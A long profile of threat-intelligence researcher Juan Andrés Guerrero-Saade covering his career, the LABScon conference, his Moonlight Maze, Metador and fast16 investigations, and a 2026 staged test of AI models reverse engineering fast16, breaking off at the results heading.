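# Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade: a career in threat intelligence, from Kaspersky to SentinelLABS

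## His posts, teaching and conference

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, known as JAGS, is a threat intelligence researcher who investigates hacking by states. He worked for the Russian security company Kaspersky and for Chronicle, a security company that Google's parent Alphabet created. He later led SentinelLABS, the research group of the American security company SentinelOne. He founded SentinelLABS's conference, LABScon, has taught at Johns Hopkins University, and co-hosts a podcast. Since 2026 he has been a Distinguished Fellow at SentinelOne and an adviser to its executives.

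Threat intelligence is research into who is hacking whom, with what tools and for what purpose. Much of it concerns advanced persistent threats (APTs), which are skilled, well-funded hacking groups, usually tied to a state, that stay in their targets' networks for a long time. To stay there, they rely on implants, malicious programs that they leave on a machine to spy on, control or sabotage it.

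An investigation often begins when a customer's security software flags one such file, or somebody uploads it to a shared malware collection. The researcher has the finished program but not its source code, so they must reverse engineer it, working out what it does from the machine instructions. A tool such as IDA Pro turns the raw bytes into readable instructions. The researcher then goes through the functions, looks for encryption keys and the addresses of the servers the implant contacts, and writes search rules to find related files.

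Much of the work in reverse engineering malware is separating the attackers' own code from library code. This is especially hard with programs written in Go, which include their libraries, so even a small implant can contain thousands of functions. In October 2021 Guerrero-Saade published *AlphaGolang*, a step-by-step method with a set of scripts for IDA Pro. On its page of his articles, SentinelLABS presents it as a rebuttal of the belief that Go malware is hard to reverse engineer.

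Attribution means working out who is behind a hacking operation and how confident to be in the answer. The evidence is indirect, such as code or a server shared by two operations, or the choice of victims, and attackers can fake some of it. Guerrero-Saade wrote about one kind of fakery in January 2022, when he asked whether any real hacktivists (politically motivated hackers) were left, or whether they had all become a cover for states that steal and leak documents. Some cases are never attributed. SentinelLABS could describe Metador, the group he made public later that year, but could not identify who was behind it.

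### From Ecuador to Chronicle

Most public information about his early career comes from conference speaker biographies, which the speaker or an employer normally supplies. They agree fairly well on the order of his posts but give few dates, and several posts have no independent confirmation.

Ringzer0 organises a security conference in Ottawa that Guerrero-Saade advises. Its page *Advisory Board // Juan Andres Guerro-Sade* describes his earlier interdisciplinary research in philosophical logic and the philosophy of AI, but gives no university, degree or year.

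His next known job was as a Senior Cybersecurity and National Security Advisor in Ecuador. RSA Conference's *Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade*, which dates from his time at Kaspersky, describes him as an adviser to the country's president, while nearly all the later biographies describe him as an adviser to its government. Both can be true, since a president's adviser also works for the government, but the broader description is safer. The biographies give no dates for the job, which came before 2014.

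That year, according to RSA Conference, he joined Kaspersky's Global Research and Analysis Team (GReAT) to work on targeted attacks. GReAT investigates espionage groups and publishes on them. Kaspersky's author page for him lists him as a Senior Security Researcher, while later biographies say he was a Principal Security Researcher, so he was presumably promoted.

The official biographies then go straight from GReAT to Chronicle, leaving out a job at the threat intelligence company Recorded Future. On 14 May 2018 the podcast Security Conversations released an interview titled *Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, Principal Security Researcher, Recorded Future*, and its notes listed him as a member of the company's research team, the Insikt Group. The notes are very likely right about where he worked, because they were written at the time and he was the guest. It is unclear how long he stayed or why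 his biographies later left the job out.

The biographies give no dates for his time at Chronicle, but the interview indicates that he joined no earlier than the middle of May 2018, if the notes were current. DARPA's *Mr. Juan Guerrero-Saade*, the US defence research agency's speaker page for an October 2022 panel, gives his title there as "Research Tsar" and describes him as the founding researcher of a team called Uppercase. LABScon's *Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade*, his official biography for 2026, omits both the title and the team, and states that he "led multiple threat intelligence teams" at Google and Chronicle. That is a larger claim than being the founding researcher of one team, and there is no outside account of his time at the company to check it against.

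He co-founded a start-up after Chronicle or around the same time. In 2022, DARPA described it only as a "stealth" company, meaning one that does not yet publicise its work. By 2024, his biographies named Stairwell, a security company. The two are almost certainly the same firm, though there is no confirmation in his biographies. Stairwell is not in the 2026 version.

### SentinelOne and the question of who led SentinelLABS

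He was at SentinelOne by 2021. The earliest posts SentinelOne lists for him include one on Meteor, a destructive program that hit Iran's railways in July 2021, and others on a hack of the Russian government and on poisoned installers aimed at Ukrainian officials. All of them came before the *AlphaGolang* post of October 2021.

Guerrero-Saade was senior director of SentinelLABS in October 2022. Black Hat's *Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade*, a speaker page for the large security conference in Las Vegas in August 2024, lists him as associate vice president of research. A year later, LABScon's *Steps to an Ecology of Cyber* listed him as Executive Director for Intelligence and Security Research. In April 2026, SentinelOne's press release *The World's Elite Security Researchers Head to Arizona for LABScon 2026* called him vice president for intelligence and security research and Senior Technical Fellow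 for AI innovation. By the conference that September, he was Distinguished Fellow and adviser to the executive leadership team.

Guerrero-Saade's biographies routinely describe him as having led SentinelLABS, but it is unclear when he started or stopped. When the first LABScon opened in September 2022, SentinelOne (2022) gave the title "Head of SentinelLabs" to Migo Kedem, its vice president for growth. Guerrero-Saade was a senior director of the group at about the same time, and InfoconDB's *Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade*, an undated entry in a database of conference talks, describes him as leading "research at SentinelLabs". Most likely, he ran the research while Kedem was formally head of the group, and took over the whole group later.

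It is even harder to date when he stopped leading SentinelLabs. His 2025 biography introduces his earlier jobs with the words "Before leading SentinelLabs", so he had led the group by then, but he may or may not still have been leading it. His 2026 biography does not mention leading it. Neither he nor SentinelOne appears to have announced a handover or given a reason for one. His change of title between April and September 2026 looks like a move out of management, since a "fellow" at a technology company is usually a senior expert who does not run a department. He may have handed over the daily running of the group well before then.

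He continued to do research. In July 2026, he and Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro published a test that used fast16, a malware case he had worked on, to evaluate AI models.

### Wipers and a poisoned phone app

Most of the reports he published at SentinelLABS between 2022 and 2024 dealt with attacks that were still unfolding, several of them in the war in Ukraine. On 23 February 2022, the day before Russia's full-scale invasion, he described HermeticWiper, a wiper, or data-destroying program, that was erasing Windows machines at Ukrainian organisations. His early analysis included search rules so that other defenders could look for the program at once. On 31 March he reported on the attack that had disabled thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe in the first hours of the invasion. The network's operator, Viasat, had just explained that the intruders sent the modems destructive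 commands through its management system. Guerrero-Saade thought it more plausible that they had used that access to push out AcidRain, a wiper built for such devices, and he argued that people were playing down the most consequential cyberattack of the invasion. Viasat then told reporters that the finding was consistent with its own account, which makes this one of his better-supported claims. In March 2023 he wrote about a supply-chain attack, in which intruders tamper with a product before it reaches customers, on the office telephone software maker 3CX. People who installed the company's desktop app also got the first stage of a chain of malware that ended in a program for stealing information. A year later he and Tom Hegel reported AcidPour, a new variant of AcidRain. SentinelLABS wrote only that it "could be targeting telecoms networks in Ukraine".

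### The post at Johns Hopkins

His academic post is at the Alperovitch Institute for Cybersecurity Studies, part of the School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS), Johns Hopkins's graduate school of international relations in Washington. The institute is named after Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike. Its founding director is Thomas Rid, a professor of strategic studies who also spoke at the first LABScon.

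Guerrero-Saade was an adjunct professor there by October 2022, and InfoconDB lists his subject as strategic studies. By August 2024 he was Distinguished Resident Fellow for Threat Intelligence, and in 2025 he held both titles. His 2026 biography mentions the fellowship but not the professorship, which may mean that he no longer teaches or only that the text was shortened. None of his biographies names a course. The post fits his work, since attributing hacking to a state requires some understanding of the state's aims as well as analysis of the code.

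### LABScon

SentinelOne launched LABScon, a security research conference, in September 2022 (SentinelOne, 2022). Guerrero-Saade's biographies name him as its founder, but the company's announcement did not mention him. In the announcement, Kedem described the conference's purpose as advanced collaboration and community building. There is no reason to doubt that Guerrero-Saade founded it, since he spoke for the conference in later years and no one else seems to claim the role, though the texts that credit him come from him and his employer.

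Speakers at the first conference included Chris Krebs, the first director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and Morgan Adamski of the National Security Agency. Mark Russinovich of Microsoft told the history of the malware analysis tools he had written. Mauro Vignati of the International Red Cross discussed when a civilian who helps in a digital attack becomes a combatant. SentinelLABS released its Metador findings at the conference, which the company called "our most ambitious APT research to date".

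Attendance is by invitation. SentinelOne hosts the conference and other security firms sponsor it, including Stairwell in the first year, but LABScon's *Security Research in Real Time* describes a gathering of researchers and journalists with no vendor hall or product pitches. Researchers submit proposals, and the 2026 selection committee included people from Google, Netflix, Dartmouth and Johns Hopkins as well as SentinelLABS staff.

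SentinelOne (2025) and the release for 2026 both place LABScon at the same resort in Scottsdale, Arizona, for four days in mid-September. SentinelOne's *LABScon*, the schedule for 2026, lists a reception on Wednesday evening, keynotes on Thursday, and parallel sessions on Friday, followed by a "Cyber Crime Gala". Most people leave on Saturday. There are also workshops and hacking contests. Part of the discussion is off the record, so people from government and competing companies can talk about spyware vendors or cyber conflict without being quoted in the press. Recordings of other talks come out later. SentinelOne's *LABScon26 Replay* (2026), for instance, contains the keynote in which the Harvard computer scientist James Mickens argued for hardware that can isolate the most capable AI models.

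The fifth edition, in September 2026, seems to have been the last. Guerrero-Saade, who founded the conference, co-hosts the podcast Three Buddy Problem. Its episode notes for 11 September, five days before the conference, listed a segment as "LabsCon, the last one, and JAGS on his keynote", and "The Last LABScon wrap-up" followed two weeks later.

SentinelOne does not appear to have announced the end of LABScon. Its April release described the conference as "returning for a fifth year" and gave no hint that this would be the last, and the page of 28 October with the Mickens recording describes LABScon in the usual terms. No reason for the end is public. The conference ended within a few months of Guerrero-Saade's move to an advisory role. Either event could have led to the other, or both could have followed from a decision inside the company. The podcast notes do not rule out a revival under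 another name or host.

### An award, two exhibits and a book

According to his biographies from 2024 onwards, Guerrero-Saade received a Presidential Volunteer Service Award in 2023 "for furthering U.S. cyber preparedness". The biographies don't name the organisation that put him forward or describe the volunteer work, and they are the only evidence for the award.

For years, his biographies stated that his joint work on Moonlight Maze, an espionage campaign of the 1990s, features in the permanent exhibit of the International Spy Museum in Washington. LABScon's *Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade* page for 2024 instead describes his research as "the subject of two permanent exhibits", and the 2026 version repeats this. The newer wording claims more than a second exhibit, since joint work can feature in an exhibit without being its subject. Neither version names the second exhibit, and the biography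 on Ringzer0's site, which gives his 2025 title, mentions only Moonlight Maze. A second exhibit may well exist, but it is unknown which of his investigations it shows.

Black Hat reported in 2024 that Guerrero-Saade was writing a book on Hacking Team with the journalist Lorenzo Franceschi-Bicchierai, for the publisher Union Square & Co. Hacking Team was an Italian company that sold spyware to governments. In 2015 an intruder broke into its network and put its internal files online. Guerrero-Saade's 2025 and 2026 biographies don't mention the book. There is no sign so far that it has come out, and it may be delayed or abandoned.

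## Two espionage investigations: Moonlight Maze and Metador

### Moonlight Maze

Moonlight Maze, the campaign featured at the Spy Museum, was one of the earliest detected cases of large-scale hacking for espionage. Starting in 1996, intruders broke into military, research and university networks, mostly in the United States, and copied sensitive files in bulk. Their victims included the Pentagon, NASA and the Department of Energy. Investigators claimed that a printout of the stolen material would be three times as tall as the Washington Monument. The FBI and the Department of Defense opened a large investigation in 1998, and the press reported the story the next year.

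Researchers outside government could do little with the case because much of the evidence stayed classified, as Kaspersky noted in *The hunt for the dawn of APTs* (2017). Over the years, investigators in three countries said that the intruders had evolved into Turla, a Russian-speaking espionage group known for hiding its tracks. In 2016 Thomas Rid, then at King's College London, repeated the claim at Kaspersky's annual conference, citing several people from the original investigation. Guerrero-Saade and his GReAT colleague Costin Raiu then worked with Rid and Daniel Moore, also of King's, to test it.

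Kaspersky could trace Turla back only to about 2006, a decade after Moonlight Maze began. The tools did not seem to match either, since Turla mostly attacked Windows machines and the earlier intruders had attacked Unix systems. But in 2014 Kaspersky had found a rare Turla backdoor for Linux, which it named Penquin Turla. When the researchers re-examined it, they saw that its developers had built it for versions of the Linux kernel released in 1999. They also found that Kaspersky had been wrong about its origins. The backdoor derived from LOKI2, an open-source program for smuggling data out of a network through a covert channel, which the hacker magazine Phrack had published in the late 1990s.

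This was very old code for a group to be using in attacks after 2011. The researchers hypothesized that Turla had recompiled its own old tools to use on systems that defenders watched less closely. To test this, they needed programs from the original attacks.

### The server under the desk

The Moonlight Maze intruders hid their location by working through other organisations' hacked servers. One was HRTest, a British machine that ran Solaris, a version of Unix. Its administrator, David Hedges, worked with the Metropolitan Police and the FBI to use it to monitor the intruders. For about six months, HRTest recorded every keystroke they typed and kept a copy of every program they passed through it. The intruders abandoned it in March 1999, after the first press coverage of the campaign.

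The researchers found Hedges because the FBI had failed to properly redact a document it released under freedom of information law. The search still took about a year. Hedges had retired by then, but he had kept the server under his desk, and it still worked. It held access logs, the attackers' own logs and 43 separate programs, according to the security company Pindrop.

The analysis took nine months. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu reverse engineered the programs, most of which ran on SPARC and MIPS, two processor families common in Unix machines of the time. Moore wrote software to load the logs and map which machines the intruders had reached and from where. *Penquin's Moonlit Maze*, the team's account on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, describes intruders who knew Unix well but were still learning to write malware. They logged in to each victim machine by hand and left scripts and task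 files specifying what to collect and where to send it, which let them run many machines at once. Many of their programs were open-source exploits and backdoors. The programs had no exact compilation dates, but the researchers could order the versions by their bug fixes and new features.

The intruders installed sniffers, programs that capture network traffic, on machines they had entered. They then used those same machines to break into others, so in more than a dozen cases the sniffer logged their own sessions. The intruders copied these logs to HRTest as part of their routine collection, and Hedges's archive preserved them.

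### How strong the link to Turla is

HRTest held a backdoor built on LOKI2, the same program from which Penquin Turla derived. Both toolsets also used task files and had sniffers that captured all visible traffic. The dates fit too, since the HRTest material covers 1998 and 1999, with some programs apparently from late 1996, and Turla's developers seem to have written most of the Penquin code between 1999 and 2004. Turla used Penquin against the Swiss defence contractor Ruag in 2011, and a new sample turned up in Germany in March 2017.

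The team still called a conclusion "simply premature" and described its own argument as circumstantial, which seems right. LOKI2 was public, so two groups could have adopted it independently, and its use in both toolsets proves little by itself. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu (2017) made the general point in *Walking in your enemy's shadow* that reused code shows only that the developers had access to it, whether they wrote it or found it in a forum or a book. The combination of shared methods is better evidence, as is the direction in which the intruders were developing their tools. The original investigators' testimony is also some evidence, although they may have relied on classified material that nobody else can examine.

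After the operation was exposed in 1999, the same operators moved to a new toolkit codenamed Storm Cloud, which also used LOKI2, according to a 2003 Wall Street Journal article. The researchers next needed Storm Cloud files, which could show whether the 1999 tools developed into Penquin or only resemble it. They published a contact address in the hope that another system administrator had kept some of these files.

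Others were less careful with the finding. Paganini (2017), in *Joining the dots between the ancient Moonlight Maze espionage campaigns*, wrote that the research "definitively" connected Moonlight Maze and Turla, and the notes to Cybereason's podcast episode *Moonlight Maze* describe the intrusions simply as the birth of Turla. Kaspersky's own press release used the conditional wording "if the link between Turla and Moonlight Maze is proven".

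In May 2023 the US Justice Department announced that it had disrupted Snake, one of Turla's main implants, and said the group was part of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB). The announcement strengthens the case that Turla is Russian intelligence. But The Daily Beast's *FBI Disables Russian Spying Malware That Stole Data From U.S. and Allies* dates Snake's development to 2004 at the earliest, so the announcement doesn't fill the gap after 1999.

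### Metador

The Metador operation was active when SentinelLABS found it. *The Mystery of Metador* (Guerrero-Saade, Ben Shushan Ehrlich and Milenkoski, 2022) described a previously unknown group that spied on telecoms companies, internet providers and universities in the Middle East and Africa. In *Mysterious New Hacking Group Leaves Researchers Baffled*, published in Zero Day, the journalist Kim Zetter counted at least five victims. Internet providers are useful targets because they hold sensitive data and can help an intruder track other people.

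SentinelLABS discovered Metador at a victim that nearly ten other known groups, of Chinese and Iranian origin, had also breached. Researchers call such a target a "magnet of threats", and investigators have to work out which group left which traces. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu had described an earlier one, a computer in the Middle East with implants from six groups, which led Kaspersky to discover the highly advanced Equation Group. In the Metador case, SentinelLABS noticed someone running Microsoft's console debugger, a legitimate programming tool that Windows does not include by default and that attackers rarely use. The researchers never learned how Metador got in, because the victim had been infected for several months before it installed SentinelOne's security product.

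The debugger was the start of a chain that loaded two implants. SentinelLABS named the first one metaMain, while Mafalda was the developers' own name for the second. The chain ran as follows:

- Five or six minutes after the computer started, a hidden Windows trigger launched the debugger.
- A script told the debugger to insert a small piece of code into a legitimate program, usually the Windows disk defragmenter.
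- That code decrypted metaMain and loaded it into memory.
- metaMain then decrypted Mafalda and loaded it in the same way.

Neither implant was ever stored unencrypted on disk, which makes both hard to find by scanning files. metaMain could log keystrokes, take screenshots and transfer files, but here the attackers used it mostly as a loader and relied mainly on Mafalda. A version of Mafalda from April 2021 had 54 commands, and one from that December had 67, including one that copied the file where Chrome keeps the key protecting its cookies. The later version was also much harder to reverse engineer. According to Guerrero-Saade and colleagues, the developers deployed it in response to the arrival of SentinelOne's product. The code also referred to an implant called Cryshell, which relayed traffic inside a victim's network, and to a Linux implant. The researchers recovered neither, and the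 two may be the same program.

Metador used a single external internet address for each victim network at a time. A defender who finds an attacker's server normally looks for other networks that contact it, but each Metador server led to only one victim. *Wave your false flags! Deception tactics muddying attribution in targeted attacks* (Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade, 2016) had described the reuse of servers as often the most telling sign that a known group was back. All the confirmed Metador servers were at the same Dutch hosting company, and by searching for machines with a similar set-up the researchers found one more, along with a suspicious web domain. They believed they had seen only a small part of the group's operations.

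### The clues to Metador's identity

The developers left a lot of text in their code. Some of them wrote fluent English, one in a casual style with "LOL" and smiley faces and another more formally. The code also contained Spanish. Mafalda was programmed to receive the word "nada" when the server had no tasks for it, and it shares its name with an Argentine comic strip popular across the Spanish-speaking world. Another string quoted a song by the British band The Sisters of Mercy. The name Metador combines the phrase "I am meta", from one of the implants' logs, with a reference to the Spanish.

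One Mafalda build contained a compilation time an hour ahead of the UTC timestamp in the same file, so the developer's computer was probably set to UTC+1. In late April, that fits Britain and Portugal, among other places, but not Argentina or mainland Spain, which is on UTC+2 at that time of year. However, the developer could have set the clock to any time. The operators' hours of activity didn't establish their location either, because they may have been matching the victims' working day.

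Notes in the code suggest that the developers wrote for a separate team of operators, and one note warned the operators against doing "anything stupid". This division of labour, the mix of languages and the cost of maintaining two complex implants led the researchers to "vaguely suspect" a contractor, perhaps one not tied to a single country. Judging by its victims, the group seemed to serve a state's interests, but many states would like access to telecoms companies in the Middle East. The largest gap was that the code and servers had no obvious overlap with those of any known group. A link to an earlier operation could have pointed to a culprit, and the other clues could then have supported that attribution.

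The authors asked for help when they presented the case at the first LABScon, as Dark Reading's *Researchers Uncover Mysterious 'Metador' Cyber-Espionage Group* (2022) reported. They had already contacted GReAT, Guerrero-Saade's old team, because a label in metaMain's code made them suspect that the group was abusing a Kaspersky product. The suspicion proved wrong, but GReAT shared its expertise and data from its customers' machines.

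No public attribution seems to have followed. As of May 2025, Malpedia, a malware catalogue run by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, listed only two reports on Metador. SentinelOne published both in 2022, and the later one covered how Mafalda resists analysis. The short list does not mean that the group has stopped, because a catalogue can miss reports and companies share some findings only with paying customers. The group may have replaced the tools that SentinelLABS exposed.

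### Why neither case reached a firm answer

The Moonlight Maze team started with a suspect and had to find out whether the evidence supported the accusation, so they risked seeing resemblances because they were looking for them. The Metador team had recent implants but no suspect to compare them with. Researchers still know more about the daily work of the 1990s intruders than about Metador's, because HRTest captured what they typed. Publishing on a live group also warns it to change its tools, which was less of a concern with Moonlight Maze and later with fast16, old malware that Guerrero-Saade also helped to recover.

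Planted evidence could mislead investigators in either case. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade argued that attackers already knew which clues researchers rely on and were faking them. In one of their examples, from November 2012, the Turla group realised that a victim's security team was about to discover it. The group installed rare Chinese malware that contacted servers in Beijing, then removed its own implant and left. The security team spent many hours pursuing the wrong suspect. Metador's song lyric and comic strip could also be decoys. The notes to the operators are less likely to be decoys because they had a practical use, but nobody can rule it out.

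Some experts doubt that a false flag can fool everyone, as The Cipher Brief reported, and a single false lead is rarely enough. The examples in the 2016 paper partly support them, because researchers saw through most of the tricks, but nobody can list deceptions that went undetected. A more serious weakness is that the paper leaves out some evidence for legal and commercial reasons, so readers have to take parts of the argument on trust.

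The paper is a poor defence of Moscow, though its timing also invites suspicion. They worked for a Russian company and, as SecurityWeek's *False Flags and Mis-Direction in Hacker Attribution* pointed out, presented the paper two days before the US government publicly accused Russia of hacking American political organisations. But in it they argued that Sofacy, a group widely thought to belong to Russian intelligence, had probably posed as hackers loyal to the Islamic State.

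Real tools can also mislead investigators if they have changed hands. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu's 2017 paper dealt with fourth-party collection, in which one spy agency collects what another is stealing, either by intercepting the data in transit or by breaking into the other agency's servers. GReAT had found an apparent example on a server controlled by the espionage group NetTraveler, where someone had installed a backdoor that the group itself did not need. An agency with that kind of access can copy the other side's tools and use them to make its own attacks look like the other side's. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu concluded that private researchers should group similar activity together and mostly leave naming the culprits to intelligence agencies, which have other sources. By this reasoning, even proof that Penquin descended from the Moonlight Maze tools would not show that the same people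 were behind both.

The problem with this argument is that it applies to almost any finding. Outsiders cannot observe data being intercepted, and the authors admitted they could not be sure what the NetTraveler backdoor was for. They also called this kind of misattribution an "extreme outlier". Leaving attribution to intelligence agencies does not solve the problem either, because agencies often cannot publish their evidence. Declining to name anyone is also convenient for a company that wants customers in many countries.

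Guerrero-Saade had made a similar complaint himself in *The ethics and perils of APT research* (2016), first given as a conference paper in 2015. He wrote that companies avoided conclusions that might upset potential customers. His main argument was that firms researching state hacking had become intelligence brokers without noticing, and let sales and marketing decide what to release. Public reports brought in business but antagonised agencies that could retaliate against the company or its staff. He wanted each firm to appoint a strategist with the power to decide who should learn what, and he expected public reports to largely disappear as a result.

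This remedy would let the strategist withhold findings even from the customer whose network had been hacked, supposedly for the customer's own good. And if reports stayed private, other researchers could no longer catch a company that exaggerated or invented a threat. Guerrero-Saade foresaw the second problem and suggested, among other things, that independent academic teams could re-examine the original files. He also argued that anti-malware companies were safer places for such research because they had other income, but acknowledged that this might sound self-serving because he worked for one.

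Guerrero-Saade published both investigations. Kaspersky released the full Moonlight Maze study with rules for finding related files, in a campaign that also advertised its paid intelligence service. SentinelLABS published Metador's server addresses and file fingerprints so other companies could search their own data for the group. It also reported that the group had escaped everyone else's notice but rushed to rebuild its main implant once SentinelOne's product arrived, an account that flattered the company. Outsiders who obtain the files can check that the implant's December version is harder to analyse, but not why the developers changed it.

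## fast16 and the test of AI models built from it

In April 2026 Guerrero-Saade and Vitaly Kamluk, an independent researcher working for SentinelOne, published their analysis of fast16, a sabotage program from 2005 that made engineering software produce wrong results. Three months later Guerrero-Saade and Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, an AI researcher at SentinelLABS, used the case to test whether AI models could do the whole investigation themselves.

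### From a scripting language to an NSA list

Lua is a small scripting language that developers can build into a larger program. Several advanced spying tools, including Flame, contained a Lua engine, which let their operators add functions to an infected machine without recompiling the malware. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) explains that the researchers wondered whether these tools had a common origin, so they searched old malware for the earliest example. They found no common origin, but they found svcmgmt.exe, a program compiled in August 2005 that looked like an ordinary Windows service and held encrypted Lua code.

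The compiler had left a file path inside svcmgmt.exe that pointed to fast16, a driver (a program that runs in the core of the operating system). The driver file, fast16.sys, was one of three components packed inside svcmgmt.exe.

The name fast16 had been public since April 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One leaked file listed drivers that NSA operators might find on a machine they had broken into, so that they could avoid clashing with other countries' hackers. The note for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on".

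Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026) gives a different order of events, in which Guerrero-Saade first noticed the name in the leak and found the program in 2019. Both accounts can be true if he already had the name in mind when he searched for Lua. Somebody uploaded the program to VirusTotal, a shared malware collection, in October 2017, and in 2026 only one of the antivirus engines there flagged it.

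### How the driver altered calculations

The driver loaded early while Windows was starting and intercepted programs as the computer read them from disk. It looked for programs built with Intel's compiler and compared their code with 101 rules. When a rule matched, the driver could change the code in memory. Most rules dealt with ordinary instructions that control the order of a program's steps, but one inserted a long block of arithmetic that rescaled the program's numbers.

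To identify the software the attackers were targeting, the researchers turned the rules into search patterns and ran them over a large collection of programs from the period. Fewer than ten files matched two or more patterns. The strongest candidates were LS-DYNA, which engineers use to simulate crashes and explosions; PKPM, a Chinese structural engineering package; and MOHID, which models water. SentinelLABS singled out LS-DYNA because published reports had linked it to Iranian research relevant to nuclear weapons.

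The program svcmgmt.exe copied itself across the local network using weak or default administrator passwords, and could install the driver on each machine it reached. Where it did, an engineer who repeated a doubtful calculation on a second computer at the same site would get the same wrong answer. The program was built to stay inside the target's network, according to Symantec's *Fast16* (2026), so a computer elsewhere could still have exposed the error. The program did not install itself if it found any of 18 security products.

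Within days of the April publication, the security researcher Ruben Santamarta analyzed fast16's block of arithmetic in *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (Reversemode, 2026). He found that the code waited until the simulation had reached a certain point, then set two thresholds. It left values below the first unchanged, replaced values above the second with a constant, and mapped those in between linearly. Santamarta thought LS-DYNA was a likely target but had no solid evidence, and he doubted that anyone would ever identify the physical process.

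Symantec did so in May, confirming LS-DYNA as a target along with AUTODYN, a similar program that SentinelLABS had not named. Two of the three sabotage routines it described first checked that the simulation used a mathematical model of high explosives. They then began lowering the calculated pressure once the material's density passed 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Symantec states that uranium reaches that density only when an implosion compresses it, as in a nuclear weapon.

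In the LS-DYNA routine, the reduction grew linearly with density, from nothing at 30 to 99 per cent at 60. At a density of 33, the result would be about 90 per cent of the true value.

Santamarta's figures support Symantec's reading. The settings he had extracted but could not interpret included 60, 48 and 19. The first two appear in Symantec's analysis as densities, and 19 is close to the normal density of uranium. Tungsten and gold are about as dense, so the 19 would prove little by itself.

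It is less clear what the engineers would have seen. Zero Day reports that the false data would have made a working design look like a failure. But when Symantec tested the LS-DYNA routine, the simulated material compressed more than it should have, and the company left open whether users would have seen false failures, false successes or just odd results. The physicist David Albright, whose Institute for Science and International Security advised Symantec, expected the errors mainly to waste time and lower morale, and doubted that they would have reached real equipment. SentinelLABS had suggested in April, before anyone had confirmed the target, that such errors might contribute to catastrophic damage.

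### The United States and Iran

The code is good evidence of which programs the attackers wanted to alter and when they were working, but their identity and target are inferred. SentinelLABS called fast16 state-level work but did not name a state. SecurityWeek went further in *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions*, writing that the malware "may have been developed by the United States".

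That suspicion rests mainly on the leaked list. The NSA evidently knew of a driver called fast16 and told its operators not to worry about it, which fits an American or allied tool. But the list also covered other countries' implants, so the entry does not establish who wrote fast16. According to Zero Day, it was probably the United States, Israel or another ally.

The case for Iran as the target is stronger. According to Albright, academic publications show that Iranians were using both LS-DYNA and AUTODYN at the time. The focus on uranium also fits Iran's programme. American intelligence later concluded that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003, two years before the compilation date. Albright believes that a smaller effort continued with computer simulations alone, which would have made the software a more attractive target. But he told Zero Day that he could not rule out North Korea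 or possibly Syria, so the article's description of nuclear experts as "certain" about Iran is too strong. Costin Raiu, who had worked with Guerrero-Saade on Moonlight Maze, had "medium-high confidence" in the Iranian theory, according to *Newly Deciphered Sabotage Malware May Have Targeted Iran’s Nuclear Program*. He is not independent, since SentinelLABS thanked him for contributing to the research.

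No victim of fast16 is publicly known. The best sign that someone used it comes from its rules, which Symantec sorted into nine or ten groups, each for a different build of the simulation software. Fast16's developers seem to have added support for an older version of that software after a newer one. Perhaps the targeted engineers went back to the older version when their results looked wrong, and the attackers found out and added support for it.

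The title of SentinelLABS's paper places fast16 five years before Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel used against Iran's uranium centrifuges. The five years are counted to Stuxnet's discovery in 2010. But Stuxnet's operators had registered internet domains for it by November 2005 and got it into Iran in 2007, so Zero Day reasonably treats the two as contemporaries.

### AI as an assistant

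SentinelLabs published the AI test on 22 July 2026 as *Sol Searching*. It tested frontier models, the most capable general AI models available at a given time. Red Sky Alliance reposted the article, with some wording changed, as *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery*.

Kamluk had already tried five AI models on fast16: GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek Reasoner and Grok 4.2 Reasoning. Working alone, all five failed. At best, they concluded that the driver was a rootkit, a program that hides malware on a machine, and could not move beyond that conclusion. Most human analysts had the same first impression.

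Two of the models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were much more useful as assistants. The original analysis had taken Kamluk three weeks of dedicated work. With their help, a less experienced reverse engineer could do it in 8 to 10 hours, which is 12 to 15 times faster if Kamluk worked 40-hour weeks. This was not a controlled comparison, though. Kamluk had to discover what fast16 did, and it is unclear how much of the answer was available the second time.

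The controlled study *Decompiling the Synergy* found a smaller benefit when it tested 48 people on reverse engineering with and without AI. According to Conference Intel, novices understood software about twice as fast with AI, while experts gained almost nothing. That fits the claim that AI helped a less experienced person most, but gives little support for a gain as large as the one reported for fast16.

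Zero Day gives AI a larger role in the discovery than *Sol Searching* does. It reports that Guerrero-Saade and Kamluk turned to AI after failing for years to decipher the program, while *Sol Searching* describes the three weeks as human expert work that AI later shortened. The *Sol Searching* account is more credible because it comes from one of the people involved and gives less credit to a technology his employer sells.

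### The eight stages

For the new test, each model worked in a sandbox, a closed-off workspace with no internet connection. It had the fast16 sample, IDA Pro and a written method for reverse engineering. The researchers gave every model the same method so that differences in prompting would not affect the results. The model had to name the variables, correct the data types, sort the functions and recover the hidden components, all inside IDA Pro's database. It could explain how the program ran only after that database was good enough, and it had to tie every claim to a specific place in the code. This made it harder for a model to pass with a plausible summary based on guesswork.

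The operators then introduced new material in stages:

1. The model started with svcmgmt.exe alone and had to find the driver, the Lua code and the patching rules.
2. It received an LS-DYNA installer and had to work out whether and how fast16 would affect it.
3. It received more versions of LS-DYNA, most of which were not effective targets.
4. It received PKPM and MOHID, which the researchers had by then ruled out.
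5. It received parts of AUTODYN and had to test Symantec's claim about a version that SentinelLABS did not yet have.
6. It read the published analyses, including those by SentinelLABS, Symantec and Santamarta, and checked them against its own evidence.
7. It read examples of good threat intelligence reports and wrote one of its own.
8. It received new AUTODYN components and had to revise its conclusions without overcorrecting.

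The researchers judged each model on local analytical quality, meaning whether it made sensible technical decisions with the evidence it had, and on investigative horizon, meaning how long it kept up that quality as the evidence and workload grew. They described each model's behavior over the whole investigation instead of giving it a single score, which makes the results informative but hard for an outsider to reproduce.

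### Results by model

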